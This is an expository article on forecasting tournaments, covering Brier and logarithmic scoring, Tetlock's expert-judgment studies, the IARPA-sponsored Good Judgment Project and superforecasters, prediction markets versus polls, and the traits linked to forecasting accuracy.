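# Superforecasting, Forecasting Tournaments and Disagreement about AI Risk

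## How forecasting tournaments work and how forecasts are scored

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people give probabilities for stated events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. A typical question asks whether a country will leave the European Union by a certain date, or whether a share index will close above a certain level. In a competition that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, a small group of volunteers stayed accurate year after year, and the psychologists who had recruited them named them superforecasters. Since 2022 researchers, many of them at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), have asked both superforecasters and domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of a subject rather than their forecasting record, about the risks of advanced AI, and the answers differ widely. How much a good forecasting record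 should count in that dispute depends on what the record measures, and that depends on the questions and the scoring.

### What makes a question scorable

Most public predictions are too vague to score. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the research behind the superforecasters, gave the example of a pundit who warns that a tax increase "could" cause a recession. Nobody can show that the pundit was wrong, whether or not a recession follows, because "could" doesn't specify a probability. In *How to Win at Forecasting* (2012), Tetlock pointed out that people may take the word to mean one chance in ten million when the subject is an asteroid strike in the next 25 seconds, and 60 or 70% in another context.

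A tournament question specifies an event, a deadline and written criteria for settling the answer. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) cites a question from the 2011–2015 competition about whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The criteria for such a question must also specify whether a brawl between fishing crews counts and which sources can confirm a death. A question resolves when the criteria yield a clear answer, and only resolved questions are scored.

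Such questions are hard to write. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus, a large forecasting website, has historically had to annul about 8% of its questions. For the paper's system, in which AI agents draft questions and other agents check them for ambiguity, the estimated rate was 4%. A human expert reviewed 100 of the system's questions and found three that needed annulling. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two did not publish the required figures.

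Resolvers can be strict or lenient about doubtful cases. Under the strict instructions in *CruxBench* (2026), a test of AI systems, resolvers count only events between the start and end dates, and treat a question as unresolvable if the criteria are ambiguous, the evidence is indirect or the reports conflict. This keeps errors out of the scores but favours events that leave a clear public record.

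### The Brier score

The standard measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The forecast is a number p between 0 and 1, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is (p − y)², averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

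Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". The 80% forecast then scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08, and the scale runs from 0 to 2. This version extends easily to questions with three or more answers. Kokotajlo notes that the 2011–2015 competition used the 0–2 scale, and *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a later US government contest that also used it. Work on AI forecasters tends to use the 0–1 scale. A score of 0.16 in one study and 0.32 in another may therefore reflect the same performance. For yes-or-no questions, halving a score on the 0–2 scale converts it to the 0–1 scale.

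Tournament questions often stay open for months, and forecasters revise their forecasts as news comes in. The organisers of the later contest therefore scored the probability each forecaster held on each day and averaged the scores, so people who reached the right answer early did better than those who reached it in the last week. For the days before a person's first forecast, the organisers used the median score of the other forecasters, which limits the benefit of waiting.

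Scoring by the squared gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and states p. Her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so her expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. If she believes 70%, she expects a score of 0.21 by stating 70%, 0.25 by stating 50%, and 0.30 by stating 100%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between p and the outcome y is not a proper scoring rule, because the same forecaster would expect 0.42 by stating 70% and 0.30 by stating 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate.

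The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and it differs from the Brier score mostly in how heavily it penalizes confident errors. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 on the Brier score and 2.3 on the logarithmic score, and a forecast of 99.9% scores 0.998 and 6.9. For a forecast of 100%, the Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic score is infinite, and no later success can offset it. The choice of score matters a good deal for rare events. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ by a factor of ten, yet if the event does not happen, their Brier scores differ by only about 0.0001. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends reporting the Brier score, the logarithmic score and a measure of calibration together, since each weighs performance differently.

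### Calibration, discrimination and difficulty

A Brier score depends on the forecaster's calibration and discrimination and on the difficulty of the questions. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. When forecasts are well calibrated, events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. The forecaster deserves neither credit nor blame for the difficulty of the questions. To see how the three combine, suppose a forecaster gives 80% to five events, of which three happen, and 20% to five others, of which one happens.

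| Stated probability | Events | Happened | Frequency | Squared gap between statement and frequency | Squared gap between frequency and overall rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The ten forecasts have an average score of 0.22, which can also be calculated from three components. The first is the difficulty term. Four of the ten events happened, so a person who knew only this 40% base rate would score 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The second is the calibration error, which adds 0.02 because the forecaster was overconfident at 80%. The third is her ability to tell the likelier events from the less likely ones, which subtracts 0.04. The total is 0.24 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.22.

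A forecaster who says 40% to all ten is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and scores 0.24, slightly worse than the overconfident forecaster. *Calibeating* (2022) gives an extreme example in which it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, and only the first forecaster's predictions help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Calibration is therefore not enough to judge a forecaster without knowing how far the forecasts strayed from the base rate.

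Ten forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster. Even if the events someone forecasts at 80% happen exactly 80% of the time in the long run, three or fewer out of five will happen about a quarter of the time. Bosse and colleagues attribute this problem to each question yielding only a yes or no, however finely graded the forecast. If each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, someone who forecasts 70% scores only 0.01 better on average than someone who forecasts 60%. It takes around 340 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error.

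### Comparing one forecaster with another

A raw Brier score depends on how hard the questions are, so it means little apart from its question set. A forecaster who always states the base rate b scores b(1 − b) on average, which is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. Someone who knows only the base rate of rare events will therefore look better than a skilled forecaster of close elections. Averages can also hide which questions a forecaster is good at. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions on rare events. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the coin-toss questions scores 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin-toss questions gets a better (lower) score of about 0.1.

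When people choose their own questions, they can improve their average score by skipping the most uncertain ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster whose average score is p(1 − p) should skip every question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if she knows that probability exactly. With an average of 0.16, for instance, she should skip questions between 20% and 80%, where good forecasts are often most wanted.

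The usual way to adjust for differences in question difficulty is to compare people within each question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the mean score on a question from each person's score and divides by the standard deviation, so a mediocre score counts in a person's favour if others did badly on that question. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of a small crowd's forecast, which is the median of the previous eleven forecasts by different people. Both methods need several people to forecast the same question.

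Without that overlap, the comparison has to rely on a statistical estimate of how hard each question was. ForecastBench, FRI's running comparison of AI systems with people, works this way. Until March 2026, its official measure was a Brier score adjusted for estimated difficulty, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). It then switched to an index built from that score, on which forecasting 50% for every question scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The superforecasters in the comparison answered their questions in 2024, and today's AI systems are answering different ones. Harford (2026) notes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that, by ForecastBench's own account, the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

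### "Expert Political Judgment"

Tetlock began running small forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s, when American liberals and conservatives were arguing over how the Soviet Union would react to US policy. Mikhail Gorbachev then came to power and took a course that neither camp had predicted, yet Tetlock recalls that virtually everybody had a compelling explanation for it afterwards. People who judge their own forecasts this way learn little from events. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of the book that came out of the study, gives a later example. When the predicted weapons of mass destruction did not turn up in Iraq, some supporters of the invasion said that they would still be found, and others said that overestimating Saddam Hussein's arsenal had been the right mistake to make. To address this problem, Tetlock asked large numbers of experts standard questions and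 scored all of them by the same rules.

The forecasts ran to 2003, and the book, *Expert Political Judgment*, appeared in 2005. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, report that the study collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, in the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), count some 28,000 predictions. The larger figure probably includes each probability as a separate forecast, since the basic format had three possible answers. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an expert dividing ten points among, say, economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%.

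Tetlock compared the experts with simple forecasting methods. One, called the "chimp", gave each of the three answers an equal chance. Others predicted that the recent past would continue, and the most elaborate were statistical time-series models. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post on the book, lists the results on a scale where the average expert scores zero and higher is better.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
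|---|---|
| Statistical time-series models | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation | 0.025 |
| "Foxes" | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| "Chimp" (equal chances) | −0.01 |
| "Hedgehogs" | −0.025 |
| Base rates from the recent past (two versions) | −0.025 and −0.045 |

The average expert did only slightly better than assigning equal chances to every outcome, the "chimp" strategy, and worse than simple extrapolation. The best human forecasters could account for about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the time-series models for 47%. Base rates taken from the wrong period of history did worse than equal chances, as the bottom row shows. Experts were also overconfident. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock said that events experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

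Tetlock found that education, years of experience and access to classified information made no reliable difference to experts' accuracy, and that better-known experts tended to forecast worse. How experts thought did matter. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to every case, from foxes, who drew on many ideas and sources and doubted their own conclusions more. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, and hedgehogs did worse inside their own specialities than outside them. Foxes also learned more readily when events surprised them. By Collins's account, they then shifted their opinions by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, given their own earlier statements, while hedgehogs shifted theirs by 19%.

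The foxes' open-mindedness could make their forecasts worse. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts to split the question of whether Canada would break up into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have totaled 1, but they averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes, because each scenario seemed plausible by itself. Rescaling them to total 1 did not restore the foxes' accuracy, which fell to the hedgehogs' level.

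The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that Tetlock's study undersells experts because its questions were too hard for them and too easy for the "chimp", which stands for random guessing. Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* points out that Tetlock deliberately left out questions that specialists would find dumb, which are the ones on which experts agree and do well. Each question also came with three possible answers, which ruled out absurd guesses. In the one major comparison with laypeople, Berkeley psychology undergraduates did far worse than the experts and worse than random guessing.

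These points are fair, and they limit the finding to contested questions. They do less to explain why extrapolation rules beat the experts, who were answering the same questions in the same format. The study supports a narrower conclusion than its reputation suggests, which is that knowledge improves forecasts up to roughly the level of an attentive newspaper reader, as Gardner and Tetlock put it, and adds little after that. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock has since said it is a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to cite the book as a reason to ignore experts, as some British politicians did over Brexit.

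The experts in the study had worked alone, with no training in probability and little at stake, and they probably gave many of their answers without much thought. It was still unclear whether people could do better under other conditions. The book caught the attention of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community. According to The Atlantic's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), IARPA launched a four-year tournament in 2011 with five competing research teams, one of them run by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

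## Tournament records: the US intelligence competition of 2011–2015

IARPA named its tournament the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme. In its statement of aims, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, the agency asked for better ways to elicit, weight and combine probabilities from many intelligence analysts. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* points out that nobody had planned to look for a small set of unusually good forecasters.

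*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), reports that all five competing teams came from universities. Each team recruited its own forecasters and chose how to question them and combine their answers. The teams submitted daily probabilities on the same questions, as *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes, and the most accurate team won.

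### Questions, scoring and the control group

The intelligence community set the questions, which covered topics such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). The tournament ran for four seasons of about nine months each, with 85, 114, 147 and 136 resolved questions, or 482 in all (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd Prediction Systems*). Half of the questions stayed open for 82 days or less, and a quarter for more than 153 days.

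Kokotajlo notes that the organisers picked events that a reasonable person would give a probability between 10% and 90%. The record therefore covers uncertain political and economic events some months away, with very little on events that looked nearly impossible at the time or were more than a year or so ahead.

IARPA ranked the groups by average daily Brier score, on the 0–2 scale, and the winning group scored its own volunteers the same way. A volunteer who skipped a question received the average score of the active forecasters in her group, which removed most of the benefit of avoiding hard questions. On questions with ordered answers, such as price bands, the scoring penalized near misses less than distant ones.

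The benchmark was a control group of people who worked alone and had no training. The group's forecast on each question was the simple average of its members' probabilities.

### The Good Judgment Project's entry

Tetlock and Mellers recruited forecasters for their team, the Good Judgment Project, through professional societies, research institutes, alumni associations, email lists and word of mouth. Recruits needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests before starting. More than 80% were men. Anyone who made at least 25 forecasts, regardless of accuracy, received a gift certificate worth $150 in the first season and $250 in later ones. Between 3,000 and 4,000 people took part in each of the first two seasons, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. A radio interview with Elaine Rich, a pharmacist and superforecaster, brought in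 20,000 more volunteers for the fourth season, but many quit when they saw how much work it was, and about 5,000 remained at the end.

The project assigned new volunteers to groups at random. Some gave probabilities on their own. Others joined teams of up to 15 people, who could share information and argue but still submitted individual forecasts. Researchers call both arrangements prediction polls. From the second season, other volunteers traded in a prediction market, where a contract paid $100 in play money if an event happened and nothing otherwise. A price of $30 implies a probability of about 30%.

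After each season the project invited the top 2% of each group to become superforecasters, judging poll members by Brier score and traders by their earnings. The second season had five elite teams of 12. By the fourth season there were 261 superforecasters, with 139 in ten teams and 122 in a market of their own. The project also paid for them to travel to workshops at university campuses.

The project's official forecast combined its volunteers' forecasts. An algorithm gave more weight to people with good records, then extremized the result by moving it further from 50%. In the fourth season, the most accurate person in the ordinary teams got about 16 times as much weight as the median member.

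### The margins of victory

The tournament produced many percentages, and writers often quote them without the comparison they belong to. "60% better" means a Brier score 60% lower.

| Margin | Whose forecast | Compared with | Season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | The project's best combined forecast | Average of the control group | 1 |
| 78% | The project's best combined forecast | Average of the control group | 2 |
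| 30–70% | The project's best combined forecast | Rival university teams, among them Michigan and MIT | 1–2 |
| 34.7% | The project's best combined forecast | A prediction market of intelligence analysts | 3 |
| 21% | Superforecasters, combined | Ordinary forecasters, combined | 4 |

The figures in the top three rows come from Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, as reported by Kokotajlo. Tetlock and colleagues put the lead over the rival teams at 40%. IARPA dropped the rivals after the second season, so the 40% figure is based on two seasons' questions.

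The 60% and 78% margins compare a weighted, extremized combination of forecasts from selected and partly trained people with a plain average of forecasts from untrained people. Tetlock and colleagues credit the statistical methods with the largest part of the advantage, a gain of about 35% over unweighted averaging, and recruitment, training, and teams or markets with about 10% each. The gap between a typical project volunteer and a typical member of the public is therefore much smaller than 60%.

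In the second season, the best volunteer, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14, while equal odds on every answer would have scored 0.53. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster could score 0.14 by giving one of the two answers a probability of about 92% each time and being right 92% of the time. The average forecaster was on the correct side of 50% on 75% of days, compared with 47% expected by chance. The project's best combined forecasts were on the correct side 86% of the time.

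### Skill or luck

Any contest with thousands of entrants will have impressive winners. If 3,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, about 32 of them will get nine or ten right. When those 32 guess again, they will average about five, because their luck does not carry over. When skill also matters, this regression to the mean is only partial. If scores in two seasons have a correlation of r, people who finished above the average in one season should finish about r times as far above it in the next. The top 2% of a bell curve average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. In the next season they would fall to the mean if r were 0, and to about 1.6 standard deviations above it if r were 0.65.

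Across all the project's forecasters, the correlation between performance in one year and the next was 0.65, according to Kokotajlo. Atanasov and colleagues calculated lower correlations, 0.38 for people in polls and 0.20 for traders, among ordinary forecasters who stayed in the same kind of group for two seasons. They left out everyone who had become a superforecaster, and removing the best performers tends to lower a correlation. One large bet can also determine how much a trader earns in a season, so luck affects earnings more than Brier scores.

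Skill also carried over between subjects. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Tetlock and others examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on the 199 questions of the first two seasons, and called forecasting skill "surprisingly consistent over time". Kokotajlo adds that when the researchers sorted questions by region, length and answer format, people who did well on one set tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation.

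Tetlock and colleagues found that the superforecasters did not regress toward the mean after the first selection, although partial regression would be expected. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports the same for two consecutive years. In their first season together, the superforecasters' averaged forecasts beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth year.

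Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. That would be remarkably high if scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.65 from year to year, because only about a quarter of the top 2% should then finish in the top 2% again. But according to Atanasov and colleagues, superforecasters kept the title unless they dropped out or asked to return to the ordinary groups, so the 70% may include people who stayed without qualifying a second time.

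Luck cannot explain the superforecasters' success, because a group chosen by luck would have fallen back to the average on the next hundred questions. The superforecasters did not fall back at all, and the correlations are too low for selection alone to explain that. Something must have raised their scores after they were chosen, and the obvious candidate is working in elite teams.

### Selection and the elite teams

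The project invited all of its best forecasters into the elite groups and kept none in ordinary teams for comparison, so nobody knows how they would have done there. Being called superforecasters may itself have improved their performance. Tetlock and colleagues wanted future tournaments to test how ordinary forecasters would do if told that they were exceptional, and how superforecasters would do without the label.

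The fourth season offers a partial answer, because by then there were enough superforecasters to fill both a set of teams and a market. Atanasov and colleagues compared the combined forecasts of four groups on the same 136 questions.

| Group | People | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in teams | 139 | 0.156 | 0.009 | 0.44 |
| Superforecasters in a market | 122 | 0.173 | 0.021 | 0.43 |
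| Ordinary forecasters in teams | 430 | 0.203 | 0.008 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary forecasters in a market | 404 | 0.215 | 0.011 | 0.38 |

Superforecasters had an advantage of 23% in teams and 20% in markets. The market result is more informative because traders had no teammates to learn from. Of the 122 superforecasters in the market, 100 had come straight from ordinary groups and had never belonged to an elite team. Most of their advantage must therefore have come from whatever had put them in the top 2%. They still got some help from one another, because each trader could see a price that other strong forecasters had set.

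There is also some evidence that the elite teams helped. In the third season all superforecasters worked in elite teams, and some had already spent a year in one. The returning members scored about 0.171, while newcomers from the ordinary solo polls scored 0.196. Newcomers from teams and markets did no better than those from the solo polls. The returning members may have learned from a year among other superforecasters, or the less able or less keen may have left in the meantime.

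None of this gives a clean estimate, because superforecasters with at least one season's experience chose between teams and the market, and the project placed most newcomers according to where they had been before. The 2015 paper on superforecasters concludes that they are "partly discovered and partly created", which seems right, though the fourth-season figures suggest that discovery was the larger part.

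Atanasov and colleagues drew random pairs of superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people in each pair, and took the simple average of their forecasts. Every pair beat the 430 ordinary team members, even when the researchers applied the full weighting algorithm to the ordinary members' forecasts.

The two right-hand columns of the table show the source of the superforecasters' advantage, using the plain Brier score without the allowance for near misses. In teams, the combined forecasts of ordinary people were as well calibrated as those of superforecasters, and in markets they were slightly better calibrated. The whole difference in accuracy came from discrimination. An ordinary crowd's 70% was as reliable as a superforecaster crowd's, but the superforecasters more often said 95% or 5% and were right. These results are for crowds, and an algorithm had already adjusted the poll forecasts. Individuals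 also differed in calibration, and Tetlock and colleagues found that superforecasters improved on both measures.

Kokotajlo quotes a calibration figure of 0.01 for superforecasters from the 2015 research and at one point interprets it as an average gap of one percentage point between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. This probably makes them look better calibrated than they were, because the calibration term in the project's papers is a squared gap. For yes-or-no questions on the 0–2 scale, a value of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of about seven percentage points. Across the four seasons, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before a question closed than ordinary forecasters were at 100 days.

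### Prediction polls and prediction markets

Economists had good reason to expect the prediction markets to beat the polls. A trader who knows something the price does not reflect can profit by trading on it, which moves the price, and people without useful information have a reason to stay out. In a poll, the organisers have to decide whose forecasts to rely on.

In its second and third seasons, the project randomly assigned forecasters to prediction polls or prediction markets. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, the 2017 paper by Atanasov and others, covers more than 2,400 people and 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls, but team polls were more accurate than the market once an algorithm favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and corrected the result for underconfidence. The polls' lead was largest early in long-running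 questions. The study left out superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so its result concerns ordinary volunteers.

The markets in that comparison were continuous double auctions, in which a trader can buy only if someone else is willing to sell. This was a weakness because a typical question attracted only about 80 traders while it was open, and few of them wanted to tie up play money in a contract that would pay out months later. In the third season the project also ran a market with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it after each trade. For example, buying 100 shares at an opening price of $50 pushed the price to $59.87. The two markets had similar numbers of people, assigned at random, and the one with the market maker scored better, at 0.211 against 0.245. The difference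 was greatest on questions with few traders.

In the fourth season, all the project's markets used the market maker, and the gap between polls and markets was too small to distinguish from chance. Atanasov and colleagues extremized the prices in the superforecasters' market by the amount that had worked best the season before. This improved the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161, bringing it even closer to the superforecasters' team polls.

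Market prices also didn't reflect everything the traders knew. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, combined market prices with probabilities that people had simply reported, and the combination was more accurate than the prices alone. In a forecasting system, the choice of people seems to matter more than the choice between a poll and a market, provided the poll has a good algorithm and the market has a market maker. All of these markets used play money, and traders with real money at stake might behave differently.

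### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts, who could read classified material, by about 30%. On 1 November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in The Washington Post, citing a participant in the project, that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to intercepts and other secret data. The following April, The Washington Times (2014) relayed a similar report from National Public Radio, which credited the top 1% of forecasters.

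The supporting study came later, in a paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed ACE at IARPA, and three colleagues. The paper was circulating by 2015 and used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the column must have had some other basis, possibly results from the second season. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, say they do not know what Ignatius saw.

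Goldstein's team compared the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had opened on the government's classified network in 2010. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on the market in total, trading in points rather than money. On the 139 questions, the analysts' market scored 0.23 and the project's best method scored 0.15, which is 34.7% lower.

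That best method was All Surveys Logit, an algorithm that took recent forecasts from the project's prediction polls, weighted each person by past accuracy, expertise and test results, and extremized the combined forecast (moved it closer to 0% or 100%). Thousands of ordinary volunteers contributed to it along with the superforecasters. The 34.7% is therefore the gap between a weighted poll of one crowd and the market price set by another, and doesn't show how individuals, or superforecasters alone, compared with anyone else. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept this, and say that their company has no data on whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst.

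*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review from a research consultancy (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), challenged the 30% claim. The reviewers noted that Goldstein's team had also scored the volunteers' own prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. The reviewers concluded that much of the 34.7% probably came from the algorithm, and that the same algorithm might have raised the analysts' score if they had been answering a poll. They also objected that All Surveys Logit was chosen as the best of about twenty methods after the results were in. Goldstein's team's answer to that objection was that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of All Surveys Logit.

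Defenders of the project replied in the comments. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment wrote that most of the research in the review did not include superforecasters, and that the best results come from using forecasters and experts together. Another commenter, Tim Oliver, pointed out that the pool behind the 34.7% consisted mostly of ordinary volunteers, so the analysts had lost to a weaker opponent than is usually claimed. The reviewers had at first described the pool as superforecasters, but corrected this. Oliver also argued that nobody could say how much of the gap was due to the algorithm, since Goldstein's team had listed other possible causes. For example, the volunteers received gift certificates, and analysts may trust information too much because it is secret.

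Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler compare superforecasters with the analysts indirectly. In the fourth season, the accuracy of the superforecasters' own market did not differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit. All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% a season earlier, so a superforecaster market might have beaten the analysts' market too. This is suggestive, but the two seasons had different questions, and finding no significant difference between two methods does not show that they are equally accurate.

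The fourth-season scores that Atanasov and colleagues published also bear on the reviewers' explanation. Among ordinary forecasters, weighted team polls were only 6% better than a market with a market maker, a feature the reviewers say the analysts' market shared. Superforecasters in teams were 27% better than the same market. If the third season was similar, switching the analysts from a market to a weighted poll would have closed only a small part of the gap. Having proven forecasters in the pool, and an algorithm that could weight them heavily, would account for more. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock as saying, similarly, that the project beat the analysts' market by 25 or 30%, which was about the margin by which superforecasters were beating the project's own market.

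Later publications have nonetheless repeated the stronger version of the claim. According to the review's comment thread, Mellers, Tetlock and others wrote in 2017 that Goldstein's team had found superforecasters to be roughly 30% better than analysts. Karvetski's 2021 white paper for Good Judgment, *Superforecasters*, put the figure at "over 30%". Even Atanasov and colleagues (2024) cite Goldstein's paper for the statement that elite forecasters in teams were more accurate than analysts with classified information.

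When both groups traded in markets, people with ordinary jobs and public sources did about as well as professionals with secret ones. This surprising result doesn't depend on any algorithm, but it is weak evidence about domain experts. One of the commenters, who had co-written a paper on forecasting for government, observed that analysts chose which questions to trade on and may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. A specialist in the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the price of the rouble. The tournament never compared superforecasters with people forecasting within their own specialities, which is the comparison that matters most for AI.

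It is also uncertain whether the analysts' market was the best the intelligence agencies could do. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared it with ordinary written intelligence reports and found the market significantly more accurate. Such reports use phrases like "likely" instead of numbers, so five analysts who had not worked on them read each one and estimated the probability it implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is…*, objected that the readers' own opinions had influenced these estimates. Readers whose personal forecasts were accurate were also accurate when they estimated what the reports implied, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. Their average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the apparent quality of the reports depended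 heavily on who had read them.

The intelligence agencies made little use of either system. IARPA could not find an agency willing to take over the analysts' market permanently, and the market's funding ran out in 2020. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited it. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the programmes, and none had heard of an attempt to include forecasts from prediction polls in a finished report. When asked how such projects could become permanent, 60% of the interviewees cited bureaucratic politics as an obstacle, 56% said analysts or decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities, and 48% said people did not know how accurate the forecasts had been.

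## Correlational studies: the traits and habits of accurate forecasters

If most superforecasters were discovered rather than created, there should have been early signs of their skill. The Good Judgment Project could look for these signs because every volunteer took tests before forecasting and the project's website recorded how they worked afterwards. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* lists four explanations for the superforecasters' success: cognitive ability and style, forecasting-specific skills, motivation, and a stimulating environment. A companion paper, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, reports the detailed correlations for people who took part in both of the first two seasons and made at least 30 forecasts. Its main analysis excludes the elite teams, but including them did not change the results.

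### Traits and effort

The paper correlates each measure with the Brier score, where lower is better. The table reverses the signs, so a positive number means people with more of the trait were more accurate.

| Trait or habit | How the project measured it | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of updating | Forecasts per question, including the first | 0.49 |
| Deliberation time | Time spent viewing a question before forecasting (second season only) | 0.30 |
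| Fluid intelligence | Raven's matrices, 12 puzzles about completing a visual pattern | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge | True–false tests on current affairs, one per season | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Cognitive reflection | Short questions with a tempting wrong answer (original test and extension) | 0.15 and 0.14 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Agreement with seven statements about weighing evidence against one's own beliefs | 0.10 |
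| Numeracy | Three mathematical problems | 0.09 |
| Thinking like a fox | One question asking people to place themselves between fox and hedgehog | 0.09 |
| Low need for closure | Eleven statements about wanting quick, definite answers | 0.03 |
| Questions attempted | Number out of 199 | −0.07 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the measure accounts for, so Raven's scores account for about 5% of the variation in accuracy and open-mindedness for 1%. In the paper's table, 0.59 is the correlation between the two political knowledge tests, but the text at one point gives it as the correlation between political knowledge and accuracy.

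Some of these figures probably understate the traits' importance, because correlations shrink when people's scores are similar. The volunteers were already a select group, averaging 2.10 out of 3 on the original reflection test, about the same as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The numeracy problems were so easy that between 86% and 93% of people got each one right, so the low correlation for numeracy is weak evidence about whether skill with numbers helps.

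The result for foxes is surprising because they clearly beat hedgehogs in *Expert Political Judgment*. The difference may come mostly from how the studies identified foxes, since Tetlock's earlier study sorted experts by a questionnaire and this one relied on a single self-description.

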